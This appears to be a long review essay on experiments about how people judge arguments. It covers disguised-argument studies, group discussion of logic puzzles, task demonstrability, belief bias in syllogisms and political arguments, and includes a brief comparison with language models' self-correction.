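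Still, some people may have recognised their own argument without saying so. People with the right answer reported noticing more often, and the same may be true of those who noticed but stayed silent. If they accepted the argument because they knew it was theirs, they would have raised the acceptance rate for valid arguments in particular, making it look as if people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. But the effect would have to be large to explain the whole gap. In Experiment 1, about 17 of the 44 people with valid answers would have had to recognise their argument, accept it for that reason and then deny having noticed, while none of the 64 people with invalid answers did so.

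Forgetting is also not enough to explain why people miss a swap. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes participants who missed the change even though they could recall their original choice fairly accurately. In the three experiments of *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. The half who missed the swap in the argument experiments may therefore include people who would have spotted it in a different setting.

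### Keeping an answer because it seems to be one's own

A participant could also reject the argument without finding a flaw in it, because she preferred to keep what she took to be her own answer. The same four researchers later measured this preference on its own in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018). They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them someone else's estimates without any arguments.

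On some questions they made the same kind of swap. For example, a participant who had estimated 66 years would read that she had said 76 and that another participant had said 66. The researchers then measured how far she moved from the number she believed was hers towards the number she believed was a stranger's. They called this the weight of advice:

weight = |final answer − answer attributed to her| ÷ |"advice" − answer attributed to her|

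The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 76, 0.5 if she settled halfway, and 1 if she went back to 66. Across four experiments, the average weight among people who missed the swap was between 0.22 and 0.39. A weight of 0.39 would put her final answer at about 72. So the label led people to favour a number they had never given over one they had given minutes before.

The highest figure came from the first experiment, where the advice was a number that participants had already given and the "own" answer was new to them. Repetition tends to make a statement seem truer. When both numbers were the participant's own, and so equally familiar, the weight fell to 0.26. In the argument experiments, familiarity may also have led people to accept their own arguments slightly more often than they would have accepted a real stranger's.

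The preference did not weaken when the researchers asked people to answer as quickly as possible, which suggests that it does not depend on thinking up reasons. Trouche and his co-authors regard it as a sensible default, because other people's interests seldom match one's own exactly, and they expect trust or a good argument to override it. If people applied the same default to the syllogisms, some of the 56% and 58% who rejected their own argument were keeping the answer they believed was theirs without scrutinising any argument. This possibility weakens the evidence for strictness, at least if strictness is supposed to come from closer reading. It weakens the evidence for discrimination less, because a general preference for one's own answer should lead people to reject valid and invalid arguments alike.

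### Is it the author or the disagreement?

The swap made participants believe both that someone else had written the argument and that they disagreed with its conclusion. To separate the effects of these beliefs, the researchers would have needed a condition in which participants thought their own argument was a stranger's but remembered their own answer correctly, so that they agreed with the supposed stranger.

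Trouche and colleagues attribute their results mainly to disagreement. They liken the results to belief bias, and suggest that people examine any argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Mercier and Sperber likewise expect the speaker's identity to affect how much effort a listener puts into understanding an argument, but not what she concludes for a given amount of effort. For example, a competent audience should find a mathematical proof equally convincing whether it comes from a scoundrel or an honest person.

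In an earlier set of studies, *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, Mata, Fiedler and colleagues (2013) asked participants to examine answers to reasoning problems, varying only whether the answers were attributed to other people or to nobody. Participants who considered others more biased than themselves detected more errors when the answers were attributed to other people, and they also seemed to think more deliberately. Participants who did not consider others more biased tended to do worse. The comparison was with anonymous answers, not the participants' own, but it suggests that attributing an argument to someone else helps only readers who already expect others to reason badly.

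### Later comparisons

No direct replication of the 2016 study appears to have been published. Experiment 2 reproduced the main result of Experiment 1, but the same team ran both experiments with the same set of problems. Other authors still rely on the study. For example, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites it for the finding that more than half of participants rejected their own argument, which is the less informative part of the results.

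In the closest recent comparison, *Side effects may include*, Rodriguez and Oppenheimer (2025) asked 181 people to propose solutions to five practical problems, such as how to motivate a teenager who has stopped doing homework. Participants rated their own solutions from 1 to 5, listed two good and two bad consequences of each, and rated them again. Another 113 people did the same with solutions from the first group.

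The outsiders were stricter. On the homework problem, for example, people gave their own solutions an average of 3.85, while outsiders gave the same solutions 3.14. But ratings fell in both groups after people listed the consequences, by 0.20 points for those judging their own solutions and 0.28 for outsiders, and the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. In a further experiment, ratings did not fall significantly when people only rated a solution twice, or thought about how to carry it out between ratings. Both groups had evidently overlooked drawbacks that they could name when asked.

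These outsiders had lower opinions of the proposals but had not looked any further into their side effects, so they were stricter without showing the better judgement that is supposed to come with strictness. This does not contradict the argumentative theory, which predicts careful evaluation mainly where people disagree, because the outsiders had no rival proposal to defend. But it shows that giving a piece of work to someone other than its author is not enough to get it examined properly.

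Language models also correct other people's errors more often than their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, inserting identical mistakes into either a user's message or the model's own answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so the models were already able to correct these errors.

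The benefit was much smaller for the models' own mistakes. When Tsui presented those as coming from a user, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Some of the rest may have been errors that the models lacked the knowledge to see, which a change of label could not have helped them catch. The experiments with disguised arguments leave the corresponding question about people open, because participants judged only arguments they had been able to write.

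## People accept correct solutions they failed to find

Psychologists have tested whether people recognize correct arguments for answers they missed. They have used the bat-and-ball, four-card and Linda puzzles, and have either given one person a short written argument to read or let a group discuss the puzzle.

### One reader and one argument

In the first of their 2014 experiments, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris the bat and ball problem and two similar ones from Frederick's test. After answering each problem, the students read an explanation that someone had given in an earlier study. Some explanations supported the right answer and others the usual wrong one, and the researchers matched the two kinds roughly for length. None contained phrases such as "I guess" or "it's obvious", so the students could not tell how sure the writer was.

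Students who had answered wrongly read an argument for the right answer on 40 occasions and switched to it on 18 of them (45%). Students who had answered correctly read an argument for the wrong answer on 35 occasions and never switched.

The two figures come from different students, so they are weaker evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones than they appear. The students who rejected the bad arguments had just solved the problem, so they could compare each argument with their own solution, as the mathematics teacher does with homework. The experiment doesn't show whether students who could not solve the problem would have resisted a bad argument for a new wrong answer.

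Two follow-up experiments with the Linda puzzle came closer to showing this. In one, 50 people who had given the usual wrong answer read an argument for "yes" and an argument for "cannot be determined", and 21 of them (42%) switched to "yes". In the other, the researchers asked instead whether a married person was looking at another married person. Now "cannot be determined" is correct, because the answer depends on whether Linda is married. Of the 26 people who had correctly chosen it, only one switched after reading the same two arguments.

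The same words persuaded 42% of readers when they proved the conclusion and 4% when they did not, so readers were not simply impressed by something that sounded logical. Most of the 26 would presumably have failed the original puzzle, which makes this a fairer test of ordinary readers. *d′* is about 1.6, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 in the experiments with disguised arguments, though with so few readers the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.5. The bad argument was also easy to reject, and a subtler flaw might have fooled more people. The argument is about a married person looking at an unmarried one, which is not what the new question asks, and a reader could notice the mismatch without following the reasoning about Linda.

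The researchers also checked whether the argument in their main experiment was unusually persuasive. They randomly drew five correct arguments written by earlier participants and showed them to 83 new people who had the wrong answer. Of these, 41 (49%) switched, with rates for individual arguments ranging from 33% to 63%. Four of the five arguments did better than the one in the main experiment.

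Across the four experiments, people with a wrong answer read a correct argument against it 339 times and kept their answer 194 times (57%). The arguments were only a few lines long and required only simple arithmetic or the knowledge that a person is either married or not.

### What the argument adds to the answer

Each argument also included the right answer, and some people can work out why an answer is right once they know it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, separated the effect of the argument from the effect of knowing the answer by presenting the answer to the Linda puzzle in several ways. Some participants saw only how 50 earlier participants had answered. The experimenters told others that "yes" was correct, with or without an argument. Another group read a stranger's argument, which was sometimes incomplete.

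| What people with the usual wrong answer received | Switched to "yes" | Switched and could give a complete argument |
|---|---|---|
| The answers of 50 strangers | 0% | 0% |
| A stranger's incomplete argument | 22% | 15% |
| A stranger's complete argument | 50% | 33% |
| The experimenters' word | 39% | about 13% |
| The experimenters' word and a complete argument | 78% | about 49% |

None of the roughly 60 people who saw only the strangers' answers changed their minds, whether most of the strangers had said "yes" or "cannot be determined". A second chance to answer evidently does little by itself.

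The experimenters' word had much more effect. It led 39% of people to accept the correct answer, the same share as a stranger's argument had in the experiment with 166 readers. But only about a third of those who accepted the answer on authority could give a complete reason for it, compared with two-thirds of those persuaded by a stranger's complete argument. Someone who accepts a correct conclusion because she trusts its source has not recognized the argument for it. Claidière and colleagues could detect this difference because they asked people for their reasons afterwards, which a record of accepted conclusions would not have shown.

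Recognizing a correct argument seems to involve rebuilding it. One of the incomplete arguments consisted only of the remark that the answer would be true whatever Linda's marital status, and readers had to work out why. Few people found the incomplete arguments convincing, but 18 of the 26 who did then wrote out the full argument, with both cases. They had used what they read as a hint and solved the rest of the puzzle themselves. People who read complete arguments also seem to have rebuilt them, since they often restated them in different and sometimes fuller words.

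People can therefore recognize a correct short argument when they can follow every step, although more than half of those who read the argument alone failed to do so. Most of the people who recognized it could write a version of it shortly afterwards. They had lacked the idea of trying both possibilities, and could do the reasoning once they had it. Mercier and Sperber set the same condition for the student who follows a proof she would never have found. The experiments provide little evidence about arguments with a step that the reader could not have taken at all.

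### Readers who were sure of the wrong answer

More confident people did not seem harder to persuade. The 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to the Linda puzzle had rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the most common rating was the highest. Of the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference well within the range of chance. People had also rated the quality of their reasons, and those who rated them more highly were more likely to abandon them, by 46% to 30%.

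Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument gave some readers a sudden insight, so they accepted it before they had time to think of objections. *Natural born arguers*, a paper that applies the argumentative theory to teaching, likewise describes people grasping the bat-and-ball argument immediately and without effort. This could explain why prior beliefs mattered much less here than in the death penalty experiment, where readers had two studies to criticize. Reluctant readers can find more to object to in a long argument. But the researchers say the finding needs repeating with other arguments and other beliefs.

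### Passing an argument on

An argument can spread beyond its first readers only if the people it persuades can persuade others. Claidière and colleagues tested this with 423 participants in eight generations. The first generation wrote arguments about Linda, and the researchers chose four complete ones for the second generation to read. They then chose four complete arguments from the second generation, all by people who had started with the wrong answer, for the third generation to read, and repeated this for each later generation. The arguments did not become less persuasive over the eight generations.

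Stories usually decay when people retell them from memory, but someone who understands an argument can reconstruct it. The result is less surprising because the researchers removed every flawed version at each step. They showed that people who have just been persuaded can argue as well as people who found the answer themselves, but not that a good argument would survive if nobody picked out the sound versions.

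The same paper includes a simple model of how far an argument would spread without this help. In every generation, 10% of people find the right argument themselves. The others each read one argument by a random member of the previous generation. If it is correct, they understand it and pass it on with probability *T*. The share of people with the right argument, *s*, then settles where

*s* = 0.10 + 0.90 × *T* × *s*, which gives *s* = 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.90*T*)

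If *T* is 90%, the share settles at 53%. If *T* is 33%, as Claidière and colleagues measured for complete arguments, the share settles at 14%, barely above the 10% who needed no help.

Reading several arguments raises a person's chance of seeing a correct one. If each person reads three arguments and *T* is 50%, about half the population ends up with a correct argument. But under the model's assumptions, someone who fails to grasp one correct argument gains nothing from a second, so at that *T* the share can never exceed 55%, however many arguments people read. Discussion might get past this limit, because a listener who does not understand can say what is bothering her.

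### Groups with a correct member

The best-known evidence on discussion comes from David Moshman and Molly Geil's *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). They gave the Wason selection task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups.

A group has an advantage simply because it is more likely to include someone who can solve the problem. Suppose that each person has a probability *p* of solving it alone, and that a group of *n* people succeeds whenever at least one member has the answer. This is the "truth wins" pattern. One person fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the group succeeds with probability

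*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.09, the formula gives 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six. The real groups did much better, which suggests that some put together an answer no member had found alone. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, note that this happened in Moshman and Geil's study.

How often this happened is harder to infer from the formula, because the 9% success rate represents only three of 32 people. Trouche and colleagues say individuals usually succeed on this task 10% to 20% of the time. If the true rate was 20%, the formula predicts that 67% to 74% of groups would succeed, which is close to what Moshman and Geil found.

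Trouche and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the Linda puzzle. They had 98 students in Neuchâtel work alone and then in groups of three to five, which had to reach a consensus. After exclusions, 19 of 87 students (22%) solved the puzzle alone, and 14 of 22 groups (64%) solved it. With *p* = 0.22 and *n* = 4, the formula gives 63%.

The close match is partly luck. The students with the right answer happened to be concentrated in 11 groups, fewer than the formula predicts. All 11 groups adopted the right answer, so "truth wins" accounts for 11 successes. In five of them, a single student persuaded companions who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. The remaining three successes came from groups in which everybody had started with "cannot be determined".

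The record of 11 out of 11 also excludes a group that had a member with the right answer but did not adopt it. The group argued that some people, such as widowers, might not count as either "married" or "not married". The researchers excluded the group on the grounds that its members had understood the logic.

One student could nearly always persuade a group, whereas a written argument persuaded fewer than half of its readers. A speaker can rephrase an argument and answer objections, but these groups also had to agree on an answer, so some members may have given in without being convinced.

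To find out who had understood, the researchers gave everyone two new problems to solve alone. In one, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one, and participants had to say whether someone without a dog lives directly below someone with a dog. The answer is yes, whether or not the person on the third floor has a dog. The correct answer to the other problem was "cannot be determined", so nobody could get both right by answering "yes" twice.

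Of the 55 students in the successful groups, 31 solved both new problems. Trouche and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the persuaded students had understood the argument, but the 55 include the 19 students who had solved the original puzzle alone. If all 19 also solved both new problems, only 12 of the 36 students who had changed their minds did. The number could be anywhere from 12 to 31. Some who failed may have understood the first argument without seeing how it applied to dogs or market traders, but a group's agreement on an argument is an unreliable sign that each member has understood it.

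Groups of ten-year-olds gave similar results. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted that member's answer, although the children did much worse on a third problem, about a stamp collector.

The students who persuaded their groups were not always the most confident. In four of the 11 Neuchâtel groups, somebody with a wrong answer was more confident than anyone with the right answer, but the group still chose the right one. Confidence has mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in seven of the 12 where it was wrong.

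### Talking and merely looking

People in a group learn each other's answers as well as each other's arguments. To separate the effects of the two, Claidière and colleagues divided 226 students in Lyon into 12 large groups, averaging 19 members. All the students first worked alone on the bat and ball problem and the Linda puzzle. Students in six groups then discussed their answers with the people sitting around them, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but could not speak. All the groups aimed to reach a consensus.

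When students could talk, right answers spread quickly between neighbours, even in two groups where only two of 14 and three of 24 students had started with them. In silent groups, where students could only see their neighbours' answers, right answers to the Linda puzzle did not spread. Right answers to the bat and ball problem became slightly more common, but no faster than when the same students had worked alone. The silent groups were also told to agree, so a wish to agree cannot explain the difference.

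One of the discussion groups began with no correct answers, talked until nobody was changing their mind, and still had none at the end. A large group can therefore be confident, unanimous and wrong after a discussion that included no sound argument.

Things other than argument can also help. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), participants worked on the selection task in competitive auctions instead of face-to-face groups. They learned as much as people in ordinary groups and applied some of what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback about payoffs. The silent students in Lyon also had pooled information, but nobody told them which answers were right. Such feedback can replace argument only when somebody already knows the answer.

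### Answers that nobody had at the start

The selection task suits groups whose members each understand part of the problem, because the group can consider the cards one at a time. One member may see that the blue card doesn't help, and another may see that the red card is needed. Neither has the whole solution, but each can judge the other's contribution.

Something like this may be common. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analysed transcripts of 500 online groups discussing a version of the task with letters and numbers. The groups had two to five members, recruited from a crowdsourcing website, and typically exchanged only about 28 short messages. In 44% of the groups where at least one member finished with the right answer, no member had started with it.

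The average score in these groups rose from 0.59 before the discussion to 0.72 after it. Participants earned a quarter of a point for each card they correctly turned or left alone, so an average of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of people solved the task. The usual wrong answer, turning the vowel and the even number, scored 0.5, while turning only the vowel scored 0.75. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from people who stopped turning the even number but still missed the other card they needed to turn.

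Groups improved more when their members started with a wider range of answers. The number of different answers predicted improvement better than whether anyone had the right one, perhaps partly because groups that started well had less room to improve. Members who asked each other for reasons also tended to discuss more solutions, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation was 0.26 for questions about which solution to choose and roughly zero for remarks about how to run the discussion. As Karadzhov and colleagues point out, these are only associations, and success may lead to varied discussion as well as result from it.

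Discussion may be better at eliminating wrong ideas than at finding right ones. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately, on problems that required inferring a rule from evidence. Groups proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, but avoided implausible rules as well as the best. This makes sense if a single counterexample can convince everyone that a rule is wrong, while no number of fitting examples can prove it right.

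### Other populations and other people's expectations

Most participants in these experiments were European students or people paid to take online studies. Groups in societies where open disagreement is impolite might gain less from debate.

So far, they seem to gain about as much. In *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust*, Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues (2016) found that Japanese participants solved a standard logical problem significantly better in groups than alone. In a second experiment, pairs estimated the weights of animals, and the benefit of discussion appeared only in the private estimates each person gave afterwards. The researchers think participants had yielded to their partners to preserve harmony, knowing that this did not make the answer more accurate. The pairs' agreed answers understated what people had learned, whereas the agreed answers in Neuchâtel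 probably overstated it.

Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018), in *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan*, found that whenever a group member had the correct answer, the group adopted it. Most of the other groups also found the correct answer, and participants kept their gains when they later worked alone. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, found the same improvement from group discussion among Maya in Guatemala. Arguments for a correct answer were also more likely to convince participants than arguments for a wrong one, which is more direct evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

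Few people expect discussion to help this much. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, 2015) reports six studies in which people solved the selection task and then estimated how well individuals and groups would do. The participants included people from the United States, India and Japan, European managers, and psychologists who study reasoning. Participants in every sample underestimated the benefit of discussion. People did so even after someone had explained the correct answer to them, or after they had solved the problem in a group. Psychologists' intuitions about how well people judge arguments, which were too pessimistic here, are thus a poor substitute for measurement.

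### When one correct member is not enough

The benefit is smaller on some other logic problems. Massolo and Traversi gave 115 psychology students in Argentina eight syllogisms about everyday facts and asked whether each conclusion followed. Individuals were right 71% of the time, and groups of four or five 78% of the time. When only one member had given the right answer beforehand, the group adopted it in 27% of cases.

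This is far below the success rate of lone correct members in Neuchâtel, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The syllogisms had only two possible answers, so a student who guessed would be right half the time but have no good argument to offer the group. Trouche and colleagues had counted an answer as correct only if the student could justify it.

Groups were also less strict than individuals. They accepted 93% of the valid syllogisms and about 37% of the invalid ones, compared with 73% and about 31% for individuals. Groups distinguished valid from invalid syllogisms better overall, but only because they accepted more of the valid ones, as they were no better at rejecting invalid ones. They had the most trouble with invalid syllogisms whose conclusions were believable. They judged 44% of these correctly, compared with 51% for individuals, though a difference this small could be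 chance.

In a second study, Massolo and Traversi gave 111 students syllogisms with the same logical forms but with conclusions for or against abortion. Groups again did better than individuals, at 77% to 67%. But the groups' answers now fit a "majority wins" pattern better than a "truth wins" pattern, and when only one member had the correct answer, the group adopted it in seven of 17 cases. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members may have tried to win each other over to their position on abortion instead of discussing whether the conclusion followed, though they call this idea highly speculative.

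## Problems on which the better argument does not win

Psychologists who study group discussion favour puzzles whose answer a student can explain in a sentence or two. On some other problems, a group can choose the wrong answer even when a member has the right one and a correct argument for it.

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986 the conditions under which a correct member should be able to persuade the others. In plain words, a problem is demonstrable for a group when:

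1. The members agree on a system for settling it, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
3. Those who cannot solve it know enough about the system to recognize a correct solution when someone proposes one.
4. The person who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is right.

The bat and ball problem is therefore demonstrable among adults, but would not be among children who had not yet learned to subtract.

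Someone with the right answer can sometimes create the conditions for the better argument to win. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the 14-person team that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman squeezed a piece of the material from the booster rockets' seals in a clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. The material stayed squashed, so it could not have sealed a joint in the cold. The others did not need to know any rocket engineering to follow this.

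### Being right without being able to explain the mistake

Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a version of the horse-trading problem about a stamp collector. The right answer is €20, and the usual wrong answer is €10. In 13 groups, at least one member had given the right answer with a proper reason, but only 8 of these groups adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems.

Across the 13 groups, knowing who was right predicted the group's answer no better than knowing who was most confident. How much confidence mattered depends on how it is measured. When the correct member was also the single most confident child, four of six groups succeeded, compared with four of the other seven, a small difference. When the right answer's supporters were more confident on average than the other children, seven of nine groups succeeded, compared with one of the other four. With so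 few groups, even the second difference could be due to chance.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children could solve the problem but could not explain why the wrong answer was wrong. A child can work out that −60 + 70 − 80 + 90 = 20 and still have no reply to a classmate who insists that the collector lost €10 when he bought the stamp back. The child could answer that buying the stamp back begins a second deal, which makes its own profit. Emmanuel Sander and a colleague had found that how often undergraduates make this mistake depends heavily on the story. When the collector traded the same object twice, 46% gave the usual wrong answer, but only 12% did when he traded two different objects.

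On this account, the group knew all the arithmetic it needed, but the correct child could not demonstrate the answer. Some groups, however, worked on a different version, about a plane that descends 400 metres, climbs 500, descends 600 and climbs 700, and the published results combine the two versions. A plane that descends loses height, so confusion between buying and losing cannot explain any failures on that version. Age is not the whole explanation either, because Johnson and Torcivia got similar results with pairs of adults in 1967.

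A correct member may also say nothing. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies have directly observed groups, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. According to Trouche and colleagues, Aramovich and Larson found that people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves when they were not very confident. Status can also keep a good answer from being adopted. Nathan Meikle, who studies demonstrability in organizations, told Niccum that people may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right, and that a sports team may ignore a good idea because it comes from a rookie.

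A group is more likely to answer correctly when most of its members start with the correct answer, but it can still answer wrongly. *Group deliberation*, a set of course notes, reports a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which groups whose majority started with the correct answer gave it 79% of the time. *Group deliberation* implies that discussion lost the correct answer in the other 21% of cases.

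### Concepts the listeners do not have

In 1993 Iris Levin and Sara Druyan had schoolchildren discuss science problems. On one problem, children with the right answer often persuaded the others. On another, the more confident children won although they were wrong, and the children's answers were worse after the discussion than before it.

Trouche and colleagues explain that the second problem required 13-year-olds to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, which they had probably never studied. Angular speed is how fast something turns. Two horses on a merry-go-round, one near the centre and one at the rim, have the same angular speed because they complete each turn together. But the outer horse travels further in that time, so its ordinary speed is greater. A child who argues that the horses are equally fast because neither gets ahead has given a sensible reason. A classmate who says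 that the outer horse is faster may be guessing. Even if she is not, the others lack the concept they need to see that both observations are true.

Trouche and colleagues concede that groups might do no better than individuals when nobody can really understand the problem. They suggest that the children with the wrong answer may have understood the physics better than those with the right one, and may have won the others over with their arguments rather than their confidence. They write that such a result hardly counts against people's ability to recognize good arguments. They propose distinguishing arguments that use concepts the audience has mastered from arguments that use concepts it has not yet grasped. In the second case, there can be "sensible arguments defending the wrong answer".

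This is a reasonable defence of the argumentative theory, which does not claim that listeners can follow arguments that use concepts they lack. But it means the theory does not cover the hardest kind of recognition, in which the judge could not have produced the argument because she lacks one of its concepts. The defence is also of little use to the listeners. The children could not tell that they were missing a concept, and a discussion in which sensible reasons win feels the same whether or not the conclusion is true.

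### Disagreement about the method

Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported a third kind of failure in 1999. They gave people reasoning problems and then, for each problem, one argument for the normative answer and one for a different answer. The normative answer is the one that standard theories of logic, probability or decision prescribe. On most problems, more people moved towards the normative answer than away from it. But on problems about base rates, the argument for the normative answer was no more convincing than the other argument.

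A base rate is how common something is in general. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease, though many people say 95%. Among 1,000 people, the test would give a positive result for the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so only about 1 in 51 of those who test positive has the disease.

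A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still reject the answer. People usually take a medical test for a reason, such as a symptom, so the rate in the whole population may be the wrong starting point. More arithmetic cannot settle this objection, because it is about whether the problem supplies the right information and whether the calculation suits the problem.

Stanovich and West noted that specialists had long disagreed about the right answers to such problems, and still disagreed about some of them. Trouche and colleagues are not surprised that untrained people could not settle what experts had struggled to agree on. They add that participants could not be expected to discover Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculation, by themselves. However, these participants did not have to discover the argument, because they had it in front of them. When experts disagree about the method,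 lay readers' reactions may be weak evidence of which side is right.

With four conditions, it is easy to explain any failure afterwards by finding one the group did not meet. A fair test would check the conditions before the discussion, for example by asking the children about angular speed. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, developed a questionnaire that partly meets this need. As Niccum describes it, they wrote 42 statements, such as "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do". About 200 people rated how well each statement fitted each condition, and the researchers kept the best 12. About 200 other people then used these to rate a team they had worked in. But the questionnaire records members' impressions, and a group that shares a misconception may well report that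 it understood the problem.

### Unsound arguments for believable conclusions

In logic problems, people agree on the method and the premises contain all the necessary information, so a group member with the right answer should usually persuade the others. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, found an exception. They gave 239 Argentinian students eight syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. They randomly assigned 119 students to work alone and 120 to work in groups of three to five, which had to agree on each answer.

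Half the syllogisms were valid, and half had believable conclusions. One invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, which would also be true if every writer were a famous woman and none of them acted. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of two for each kind of syllogism. The last row is calculated from the published percentages.

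| Syllogism | Students alone | Students in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | about 1.76 | about 1.82 |

Groups did better than individuals overall, with 6.07 correct answers out of eight against 5.70, because they accepted more of the valid syllogisms. But they did worse on invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. Groups were right about these half the time, no better than chance, while individuals were right 61% of the time.

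The result matters because a judge most needs to catch unsound arguments for conclusions she already believes. If she wrongly rejects a valid argument for a surprising conclusion, she misses something, but its author may return with a better explanation. But when she accepts an unsound argument for something she already believes, nobody present has a motive to object, and she ends up thinking her belief is better supported than it is. An example would be an unsound argument that an AI system is safe, read by people who hope it is. The comparison is inexact, because the students were not hoping for the conclusion they judged, that some writers were not famous women.

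Discussion made acceptance a better sign of validity only when the conclusion was hard to believe. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 81% of the arguments that individuals accepted were valid, compared with 88% of those that groups accepted. When it was believable, the figures in the table were 68% for individuals and 65% for groups. Groups distinguished valid from invalid arguments somewhat better with believable conclusions too (*d′* of roughly 1.6, against 1.3 for individuals), but they were so much more lenient with these arguments that the ones they accepted were no more likely to be valid.

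The evidence that groups did worse on invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions is weaker than the published *p*-value of 0.014 suggests, because the statistical tests counted every group member as a separate case even though all the members of a group had given the same answers. The 120 students formed between 24 and 40 groups. If one counts about 30 groups instead and assumes that scores varied as much as before, the *p*-value is about 0.12. The groups' overall advantage is no longer significant either. Only their improvement on valid syllogisms with believable conclusions remains clearly significant.

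In a second study, 115 other students did the task alone, then in groups, then alone again. On invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, they again did slightly worse in groups, a difference well within the range of chance. In groups they improved on both kinds of valid syllogism, and when working alone again they kept the improvement on those with unbelievable conclusions. Massolo and Traversi appear to have reanalysed the same students' results in 2025, because the groups' scores match, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence. The data support fairly well the claim that discussion did not help students reject invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, but it is uncertain whether discussion made them worse at it.

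Massolo and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a theory of how individuals handle syllogisms. People who find a conclusion believable try to imagine one situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true. Such a situation can exist even if the argument is invalid, but people take it as proof that the argument is valid. In the example, picturing an obscure novelist is enough. A group is more likely than a single person to find such a situation, so it may be more easily misled. To reject the argument, someone has to imagine that every writer is a famous woman, which people have little reason to do when they all agree it is false.

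This would fit Mercier and Sperber's view that when people discuss something without disagreeing, they produce support for their shared opinion and scrutinize it little. But Massolo and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because the theory was not designed for groups. They add that groups with an odd number of members could have settled their differences by voting.

### Political arguments and prior belief

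Few arguments outside a logic class are formally valid, and people rarely agree about which conclusions are believable. The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann have studied how people judge short political arguments like those they might read on social media.

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated how true they thought eight claims were, such as that abortion should be legal. They then read a 75-word argument for or against each claim and rated its quality from 1 to 6. Good arguments gave relevant evidence. Appeals to authority relied on a politician, celebrity or organization holding the view. Inconsistent arguments had a point for the other side in the middle. In one, the first point was that abortion protects women's health, the second was that it encourages people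 to treat human lives as disposable, and the third was that it protects bodily autonomy. The conclusion was that abortion should be legal.

People rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above arguments from authority. But they also rated an argument about 0.325 points higher for each step closer their own belief was to its conclusion on a seven-point scale. Over the six steps from one end of the scale to the other, that adds up to about 1.95 points, so the largest difference due to belief exceeded the largest difference due to quality.

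Other experiments by the same researchers also found that belief had a larger effect than quality, but the ratios differed. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which the effect of belief was roughly three times that of quality. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 people showed a difference of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality. The ratio depends on which arguments the experimenters write. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality would presumably have mattered more, so these studies cannot establish how much belief matters compared with quality in general.

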